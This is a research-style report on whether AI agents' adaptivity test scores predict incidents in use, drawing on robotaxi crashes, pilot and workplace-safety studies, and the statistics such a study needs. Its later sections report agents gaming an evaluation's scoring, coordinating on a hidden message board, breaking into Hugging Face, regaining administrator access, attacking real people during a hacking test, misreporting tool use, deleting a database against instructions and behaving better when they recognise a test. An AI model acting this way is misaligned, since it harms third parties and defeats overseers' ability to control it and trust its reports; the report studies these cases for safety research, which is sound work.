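An adaptivity score is useful for safety only if it forecasts harmful incidents in use. The degree to which a test score forecasts an outcome outside the test is called its predictive validity. Agents that book travel or repair software are too new to have long accident records, but people have counted crashes and injuries on roads and in workplaces for decades. Automated driving is the closest comparison, because its AI systems face unplanned conditions and companies must report their crashes.

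### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over when something goes wrong, so it needs a fallback. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, calls the goal of that fallback a minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) explains that this is a state that lowers the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not finish its trip.

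The right state for a vehicle to enter after a fault depends on the fault and the road. *Minimal risk condition*, from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might stop at once.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that a car in a "minimal risk condition" only has to be stable and stopped, and that the remaining risk need not be minimal in any objective sense.

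A proposal on the website of a Stanford law center (Stanford CIS, 2022) splits the concept in two. The attainable condition is the best state the driving system can reach given its own limits. The expected condition is the state a working driving system could reach with the same vehicle on the same road. If a collision with a deer destroys a car's sensors, stopping in the traffic lane may be the best the system can do, but it has still failed because the expected condition is stopping on the shoulder. Testers should score against the expected condition, because any system that stops at all reaches the attainable one.

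Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had planned its fallbacks as a ladder of five "degraded states":

| State | What has gone wrong | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Keep working until the end of the day |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
| 3 | A fault that puts driving performance at risk | Pull over to a safe place |
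| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

On paper, this is graceful degradation, with a safe state for each level of damage. But the levels rank faults in the car, and the crash that ended Cruise's California service did not begin with such a fault.

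### Cruise, October 2023: moving when it should have stayed

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. These details come from an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and released in redacted form. Koopman advises readers to assume that the analysis presents the company as favourably as possible.

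After a severe collision, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop. After a milder one, it was supposed to move to the outermost lane and stop there, clear of traffic. Two errors led to the wrong response:

1. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on could see little more than the pedestrian's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose the milder response.
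2. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move. But the lane's edge was wrong on its map, and the software rejected the spot.

The car would probably have stayed where it was if only one of the two errors had occurred. It would have made an emergency stop if it had identified the type of impact correctly, and with a correct map it would have determined that it was already in an acceptable place to stop.

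The ladder of degraded states limited the harm only by luck. The pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, and nearly six seconds after the impact the mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a degraded state that stopped the car. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The software never detected that a person was underneath, although her legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or program that could have contributed, so a degradation test that switched off one component after another would have missed the problem. To catch it, a test would have needed to combine working sensors with a false picture of the scene, much like the silent faults that agents accepted in ToolMaze. It would also have needed two errors at once and a person whom the software loses track of during a collision. The car should have passed only if it stayed still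 until someone had established where that person was.

Cruise might not have thought of such a test. Koopman reports that staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact with words like "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical". This is a good reason to let outsiders choose some of the scenarios.

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. He suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have discouraged the designers from making cars wait.

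### Waymo, December 2025: staying when it should have moved

On 20 December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer.

This worked for most of the afternoon. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

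Waymo (2026) told California's utilities commission that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or first responders had to retrieve it after the others. The company says ordinary traffic caused some of the stops.

The usual measure of recovery, on which 96% is an excellent score, doesn't account for where the cars stopped or what they blocked. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. (Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis probably counts stops rather than vehicles, since only 829 vehicles were in the area.) City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco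 over past failures* reports a 53-minute wait in one case.

The fallback depended on remote staff, and there were too few of them to handle the requests. Suppose the staff can answer 600 requests an hour. If cars send 500, the wait is usually short. If they send 720, the queue grows by 120 an hour, and after two hours a new request waits 24 minutes. Performance stays flat until the staff are fully occupied, then collapses, as Woods's idea of saturation predicts. This fits Waymo's statement that its approach had worked in smaller outages.

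Testing one car at one dark signal, however often, could not have revealed this. The test needed to simulate a fleet as more and more signals failed, until the remote staff fell behind. It also needed to record where cars waited, whether they trapped other cars or emergency vehicles, and how long the company took to react. Koopman, in Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars, so a test of the cars alone would have passed them.

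Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager told a city hearing that cars in a marked region no longer need to ask remote staff at dark signals. This should prevent a repeat of the same jam, but it also removes a check that might have caught a car's mistake, and it covers only one kind of surprise. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, raises the case in which a power failure also takes down wireless communications, so that cars cannot reach remote staff at all.

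Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, has reached a minimal risk condition. If it has not, he says, the car arguably belongs at a lower level of automation that still needs a human fallback.

### Counting takeovers

For years, the best-known public indicator of how well a self-driving car coped was its number of disengagements, the times when a test driver took over or the system handed back control. California required companies to report them annually. The count looks like a natural measure of adaptivity because takeovers tend to happen when the car meets something it cannot handle.

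The number of disengagements, when a test driver takes over from the self-driving system, is a poor basis for predicting crashes. *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) found that accidents in early Californian reports correlated strongly with the distance driven. A company that drives more tends to have more disengagements and more accidents, regardless of how good its cars are.

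Dividing disengagements by miles driven removes that problem but leaves others. A nervous test driver takes over early, which raises the number of disengagements and may prevent crashes. Quiet streets reduce both disengagements and crashes. A low disengagement rate can therefore come from a capable car, an inattentive driver or an easy route, so comparing companies by it is risky.

Cars without a driver have no disengagements of this kind, and California now counts stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without help. The new count has a similar weakness. Waymo objects that, without an expert reviewing each stop, people cannot always tell whether the car needed the help it got. Such counts are more useful for finding situations to investigate than for ranking systems.

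### Crashes per mile

Crash rates are a more direct measure of safety, and they now clearly favour Waymo's cars. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made the comparison in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. They read companies' crash reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 they considered.

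Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive reports a rate of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities. Allowing only for chance in a count this small, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports Waymo's own latest figures, which cover more than five times the distance.

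| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's own analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | To the end of June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271 million |
| Police-reportable crashes | 68% fewer | Not given |
| Injury crashes | 81% fewer | 82% fewer (minor injuries) |
| Crashes with serious injury or worse | Not given | 95% fewer |

The rates also vary by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes to count, it was 4% higher.

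These driving results are strong, but they are weak evidence of adaptivity. Most miles are ordinary, so a crash rate mainly measures competence, and a car that handles rare events badly could still have a low one. A traffic jam that delays an ambulance, for example, may not add any crashes to the total. Before the October crash, Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, but that record could not show what the software would do with someone under the car.

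Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses with their warning lights flashing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so a crash rate would not have revealed the original problem or the possible failure of the fix.

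Accident records also depend on what companies report. Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA about the October crash did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian. The company disclosed this only in the third report, a month later. A researcher who had used the early reports to check a test of post-collision behaviour would have counted the worst failure as an ordinary impact.

Testing whether adaptivity predicts crashes would require an adaptivity score and a crash rate for several driving systems. Even complete crash reports would not provide the crash rates, because those also depend on mileage, and Waymo is the only company in the IIHS study that publishes its driverless mileage. As IIHS points out, nobody can say how common crashes are for the others.

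### Drivers and pilots who meet the unexpected

The hazard-perception test for human drivers resembles detection in a novelty trial. People watch film of traffic and respond as soon as they see a dangerous situation developing. Horswill, Hill and Wetton compared test results from the Australian state of Queensland with crash records in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* (2015). Drivers who failed were 25% more likely to crash in the year after the test, allowing for age, sex and how much they drove. They were also 17% more likely to have crashed before it.

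The first figure is the valuable one for a tester because the scores were recorded before the crashes. The effect is modest, and the hazards were of familiar kinds, so the test measures alertness to known dangers more than adaptation to a lasting change. Still, it shows that a short test of noticing hazards can predict crashes.

Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, where an engine may fail just when they expect it to. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots emergencies from their training, some in the familiar form and some in unexpected circumstances. The pilots handled the familiar versions well, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied more. A check flight that used only the familiar versions would have measured the pilots' competence but not their adaptivity.

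Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) tried to improve on such training in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. Twenty pilots practised the same control failures in a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. The failures were predictable and unvarying for ten pilots, and unpredictable and varied for the other ten. The second group took longer to identify failures during training, but did better in a later surprise scenario that required the pilots to apply what they had learned. The two groups performed about equally in the control tests, so the advantage was specific to the surprise.

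Landman and colleagues compared two equally competent groups of pilots who differed only in how they encountered change during training, which is the structure an adaptivity test needs. In the AGNI study, Qwen3-8B was trained under a similar design, with a similar result. But both studies measured the outcome with another test. Landman and colleagues used a simulator, and airline accidents are so rare that groups of ten pilots were too small to show a difference in accidents later in their careers.

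### Safety surveys and injuries

Outcome studies are easier in workplaces, where injuries are common enough to count. Many employers survey workers about safety climate, their shared sense of how seriously the organisation takes safety, such as whether managers put it before speed. Researchers have compared the answers with injuries in enough studies that others have pooled the results.

If researchers ask about safety climate today but count last year's injuries, a bad accident may have caused a low rating. *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety Performance* (Clarke, 2006) found only a weak overall link between safety climate and accidents. The link held up across settings only in studies that measured climate first and accidents later.

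*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) found that an organisation's injuries predicted its later safety climate ratings somewhat better than the ratings predicted later injuries. Both correlations were between about −0.2 and −0.3, so better ratings went with fewer injuries, but the ratings accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in injuries. The ratings also predicted injuries less well when the researchers counted injuries over a longer period.

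A rating with so little predictive power can still help an employer with many sites decide which to inspect first, but it is not enough to certify that a particular site is safe.

Resilience ratings such as Hollnagel's grid are harder to check against accident records, whether in aviation, nuclear power, the process industries or health care. Each organisation rewrites the questions, so researchers cannot simply pool the answers as they do for safety climate. Hollnagel also objects to counting accidents, and he is partly right, since an organisation can go years without one by luck. But a hospital that pays for an assessment will want to know whether fewer patients come to harm on well-rated wards. To find out, researchers would have to ask many wards the same questions, record the ratings and count the cases of harm over the following years.

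### What carries over to AI agents

Cruise's and Waymo's fallbacks failed at deciding whether to carry on, stop or ask for help, the same decision that ImpasseBench tests in software agents. Cruise's car continued without checking, and Waymo's cars waited for help that was slow to come. Testers of agents can borrow the idea of an expected safe state, but they need to define it differently. Stopping at least leaves a car stationary, but an agent that stops halfway through a purchase may leave the customer charged without a ticket. For the railway agent, the expected state might be that there are no unexplained charges, the list of outstanding bookings is correct and a clerk has received it.

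AI agents could overload human staff in almost the same way that Waymo's cars overloaded its remote staff. If a rail operator changed its login system overnight, 500 agents might be blocked the next morning. If they asked for help as often as the best models in ImpasseBench, the operator's clerks would receive more than 450 requests at about the same time. A trial with one agent and an attentive human would score each of these requests as a success.

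Evidence about people transfers less well to AI agents. Two pilots with the same training still differ, so one may catch what the other misses, but every copy of an agent has the same weaknesses, and all of them may fail on the same day. People also change slowly, so a driver's hazard-perception score can still be informative a year later. A developer can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the old score was then measured on a different system.

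Safety climate is a property of the company that runs the agent, so no test of the agent can measure it. During the blackout, for example, one person waited 53 minutes on the hotline for someone at Waymo to answer.

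## Testing whether agents' scores predict incidents

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of AI agents' adaptivity scores with their incidents in use. A convincing study would need five things:

1. Testers run the adaptivity trials before each agent's release and deposit the scores where nobody can change them.
2. Researchers decide what counts as an incident before they see any, and how they will grade its severity and cause.
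3. Companies count the tasks each agent does, by type of work, so that researchers can calculate a rate.
4. Researchers record each agent's general capability and the safeguards around it, such as limited permissions or human approval.
5. The study covers enough systems to tell a real link from chance.

Public records contain little of the data needed for this test. The AI Incident Database has an entry for a July 2026 incident in which an agent under test acted against real people. The entry gives the date and the number of press reports, but not how much people used the agents involved. The Decoder reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. Researchers could count incidents from such logs, but they would still need the number of tasks. Companies would also have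 to monitor their agents equally closely, because otherwise the most closely monitored agents would look worse than the rest.

### How many systems and how many runs

The number of systems a study needs depends on how strong the link is. For a true correlation r, the usual approximation is

number of systems = ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the study's power, the chance of detecting the link if it exists, at 80%.

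| True correlation | Independent systems needed |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 13 |
| 0.5 | about 29 |
| 0.3 | about 85 |
| 0.2 | about 194 |

A correlation of 0.5 between adaptivity scores and incidents would be a strong result. Safety climate and workplace injuries have a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3 in magnitude. If adaptivity scores were no more strongly correlated with incidents, a study of 29 agents would probably fail to detect the correlation.

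The table also assumes that researchers know each agent's incident rate exactly. In practice they have to estimate it from rare events. If an agent completes 1,000 runs without an incident, its true rate could still be about 0.3%, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 independent runs without one (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). And if no agent in a study had an incident, researchers could not calculate a correlation between scores and incident rates.

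Telling two agents apart takes far more data. If one causes one incident per 10,000 tasks and the other causes two, researchers would need about 230,000 tasks from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Related models and unequal work

Finding 29 independent systems is harder than finding 29 models. Most leading models come from a few developers. Models from the same developer often share training data and methods, and sometimes a base model, so a weakness in one may also appear in the others. The ten models in AgentPerturb, for example, include two each from the DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families.

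Suppose a study covers 30 models, six from each of five families, and that models in the same family correlate at 0.7 on both adaptivity and incident rate. The 30 models then provide about as much information as nine independent ones. The study would reach 80% power only if the true correlation between adaptivity and incident rate were about 0.82 or stronger.

Companies also give their more capable agents riskier work, which can make a safer agent look more dangerous. Imagine that the two railway agents both make routine bookings and also handle risky jobs, such as cancelling other people's trips:

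| | Fast learner | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents per 10,000 routine jobs | 1 | 2 |
| Incidents per 10,000 risky jobs | 10 | 20 |
| Share of its work that is risky | 80% | 10% |
| Incidents per 10,000 jobs overall | 8.2 | 3.8 |

The fast learner is twice as safe at each kind of work but has more than twice the overall incident rate. AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* makes a related point about Anthropic's Mythos models. People rely more on a stronger model, so its remaining failures can do more damage even if its average behaviour improves.

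Researchers can compare agents within each type of work, but jobs of the same type will always differ somewhat. Random assignment is better. A company that uses several agents could randomly assign the jobs that any of them may do.

Safeguards may affect the incident rate even more than the choice of work does. After its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI tested how readily its models compromised infrastructure in the same kind of evaluation. In preliminary experiments, adding the harness and instructions that its customers get reduced this tendency more than 100-fold. If adaptivity doubled or halved the incident rate, a difference that large from safeguards would hide the effect.

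### A forecast checked after release

The closest existing study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), forecast a model's misbehaviour before release and checked the forecasts afterwards, though it didn't base them on adaptivity scores. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, such as lying about the use of a tool, and the resulting rates served as the forecasts. After release, the same grader counted misbehaviour in the new model's real conversations.

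The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze their predictions before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for the three earlier releases were retrospective.

Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation probably arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others, so it is weaker evidence of predictive validity than it looks. A harder test is whether the simulation beats a forecast that rates will stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, it did so in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. It did better in the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that forecast in 8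 of them.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments rather than to changes in what users asked.

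OpenAI also runs the usual kind of safety test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For banned content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these prompts predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation. This is the more worrying result for adaptivity research, because fault injection and novelty trials also use conditions chosen as likely to cause trouble. They may reveal how an agent fails without showing how often it will.

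A tester could combine the two approaches by adding faults to realistic replays of past work. Williams and colleagues replayed coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with a second model simulating the tools' replies. When the second model had access to the original session, the code and other records, a judge model mistook the simulation for the real session 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. The researchers also say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. If that is right, replays with added faults would be a good way to look for a link between adaptivity and incidents.

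Realism matters partly because models can recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, and it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. A model may recognise a test when asked without acting on it, but if it behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will be misleading. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern after finding that models' internal representations of tests and real use differ.

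Developers can check for this problem by comparing how often a model remarks that it is being tested during safety evaluations and in real use, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. In that report, the rates were similar except in tests of whether the model could be tricked into breaking its rules. Testers of adaptivity could make the same comparison for runs with injected faults, since a tool that breaks at exactly the wrong moment may look staged.

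Even a realistic test before release can be too short. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. A prediction study therefore has to follow its agents long enough to see failures that develop slowly.

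### Separating adaptivity from capability

An adaptivity score could correlate with incidents simply because more capable models score higher and make fewer mistakes. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a similar overlap with capability in about half of the safety tests it examined. The researchers combined each of 26 chat models' results on ordinary benchmarks into a capability score, then calculated the rank correlation between that score and each safety test. A test of knowledge about ethics correlated with capability at 0.82. A test of whether models avoid flattering the user correlated at −0.67, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse.

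Those models are long out of date, but the method is simple and few adaptivity tests report its result. In the AGNI experiments, success before a change correlated with success after it at 0.92 to 0.98. If only capability lowers incidents, with a correlation of −0.5, and an adaptivity score correlates with capability at 0.9, the adaptivity score will correlate with incidents at 0.9 × −0.5 = −0.45, even though adaptivity has no effect.

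Researchers can control for capability statistically, but they need more systems to do so if the other score is correlated with it. At a correlation of 0.9, they need about five times as many systems to estimate one score's separate effect with the same precision as if the two were uncorrelated. Success after a change is therefore a poor choice of predictor, since relative loss or the rate of correct stops should overlap less with capability.

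Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) offer a newer, more detailed set of candidate predictors in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model did every task five times. They also reworded the requests, changed data formats and injected faults with a probability of 20%.

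| Quality | What it measures | Pattern in newer or more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost | Little improvement; smaller models often do as well or better |
| Robustness | Share of normal accuracy kept under faults, new formats and rewording | Near the maximum for faults and formats; varies widely for rewording |
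| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Average confidence is more accurate; spotting its own failures has improved only on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds remain the most common on τ-bench |

These qualities do not improve together, so a single reliability score would hide differences that might matter for incidents. Robustness to faults is the closest to adaptivity, but it can't predict much if nearly every model scores close to the maximum. The faults were probably milder than ToolMaze's permanent ones, which sharply reduced success.

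The predictability score may also overlap with capability more than it appears to. Rabanser and colleagues summarise it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome. Ren and colleagues had found that, across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and a purer measure of calibration at 0.20.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average because good behaviour in 99% of tasks could otherwise hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Their safety score has a milder version of the same weakness. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, so an agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 10% of tasks gets the same score, 0.975, as one that commits the most serious kind (severity 1) in 2.5% of tasks.

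One paper tries to connect its twelve measures with real incidents by looking back at three failures. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database despite instructions not to, OpenAI's Operator bought something without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice. For each failure, the paper names measures that could have given a warning. This is weak evidence that the measures predict incidents, because the failures were already known and a match is easy to find with twelve measures to choose from. The paper also doesn't report how many agents with equally bad scores caused no incident. A real test would be to use the scores to pick the agents most likely to fail before anyone knew which ones had.

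### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two incidents in July 2026 show what can happen when resourceful agents meet obstacles. Both occurred during tests of hacking ability in which the models ran without their usual safeguards.

In the first, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task.

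OpenAI says an internal research model carried out most of the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The two were similar in size, but OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and for working with other agents. OpenAI concludes that persistence is "valuable, but can amplify misalignment".

Impossible tasks contributed too. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. This suggests the most relevant score would have been the rate of correct stops.

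Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board. This is the closest the incident comes to a measured relationship between resourcefulness and harm. But longer runs also give an agent more time to find a board, and OpenAI varied the amount of reasoning, not adaptivity.

### The test of Claude Mythos 5

The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI figures quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) show that it ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and that in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these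 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In one case an agent offered malicious code to a real software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the developer refused it and that AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI replayed the scenario for its October 2026 follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so their better results may not carry over to real use.

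### What the two incidents can show

The incidents show that capable agents can cause harm by finding ways around obstacles, but not whether agents with higher adaptivity scores do so more often. No such score appears to be public for Mythos 5 or for OpenAI's internal model, which METR could not query. Another internal model, which regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. Its later training was different, so Astra's near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score is weak evidence of how adaptive it was.

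GPT-5.6 Sol has mixed scores. It did poorly in the official ARC-AGI-3 test but was among the three models that lost the least performance on both AgentPerturb benchmarks. In ImpasseBench it never used up its steps but sometimes made unsafe requests. A researcher could therefore pick whichever score fits the incidents. The testers also used different tasks, harnesses and safeguards from those involved in the incidents.

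Testing whether scores correlate with incidents would require data on agents with high and low scores, including agents that caused no incidents. Investigators naturally study the agents that caused them. The 700 attackers at Hugging Face also don't count as 700 independent cases, because they were copies of two models and influenced one another through a shared message board.

AISI's figures do not give a rate for ordinary use either. Ten of 122 runs is 8.2%, but Red Sky Alliance reports that AISI describes the 19 actions as a count, not a rate. All the runs came from one challenge, which drew attention because something had gone wrong. AISI has also searched about 40,000 earlier transcripts for similar behaviour. If that search had found no other cases, the rate would be 10 in 40,000, or 0.025%, which is more than 300 times lower. Neither rate applies to customers' use of Mythos 5, which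 Anthropic offers only by invitation.

Pooling incidents from different companies would not solve this. Anthropic has reported similar cases, but its August 2026 statement, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, attributes the internet access in those cases to a configuration error, whereas AISI gave Mythos 5 access on purpose. Anthropic found four incidents in a very large search of its records, and no others as severe. All four came from tests built by the same partner, so the test environment may explain them better than any of the model's scores. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says in Scientific American that the summer's incidents involved different failures but shared a lack of monitoring.

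### What each expectation predicts

Adaptive agents could plausibly cause fewer accidents because they notice changes. They could also cause more harm when their goals or limits are wrong, because they are better at getting around obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility when they warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user never intended.

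Both could be true of the same agents. Suppose a study found these numbers of incidents per 100,000 tasks:

| Cause | High adaptivity scores | Low adaptivity scores |
|---|---|---|
| The agent missed a change | 2 | 8 |
| The agent bypassed a limit | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

A researcher who looked only at the totals would conclude that adaptivity had no effect. Researchers therefore need to classify incidents by cause, preferably without knowing the agents' scores. These observations would help to decide between the two expectations, provided the agents had similar capability, work and safeguards:

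| Where to look | Adaptivity reduces accidents | Adaptivity increases harm |
|---|---|---|
| The weeks after a tool or rule changes | Incidents rise less among high scorers | High scorers find more unauthorised workarounds |
| Tasks that nobody can complete by permitted means | High scorers recognise the barrier and stop | High scorers bypass it more often |
| Longer time limits | High scorers use the time to check and correct their work | The extra time leads to more violations |
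| Stricter permissions | High scorers keep their advantage | Their excess of incidents shrinks |

The Hugging Face incident fits the second expectation on impossible tasks and longer time limits, but only if its agents would have scored highly. Waymo's blackout and the silent faults in ToolMaze fit the first expectation, since a system that noticed the problem could have avoided some of the trouble. None of this evidence comes from comparing high and low scorers under the same conditions.

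A developer could make that comparison with a smaller experiment, without waiting for dozens of independent models. It could train two copies of a current model to be equally competent but differ in how well they handle changes, as the AGNI researchers did with Qwen3-8B. It would then give both copies the same safeguards and randomly assign low-risk jobs to them. Any systematic difference in incidents would come from the training rather than from differences in model family, capability or type of work.

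Serious incidents would be too rare for such an experiment, so researchers would have to count near misses, such as unsafe requests that the system refused. They would also have to show that near misses predict harm. The result would hold only for one model and one training method, but researchers could repeat the experiment with other developers' models to see whether it generalizes.
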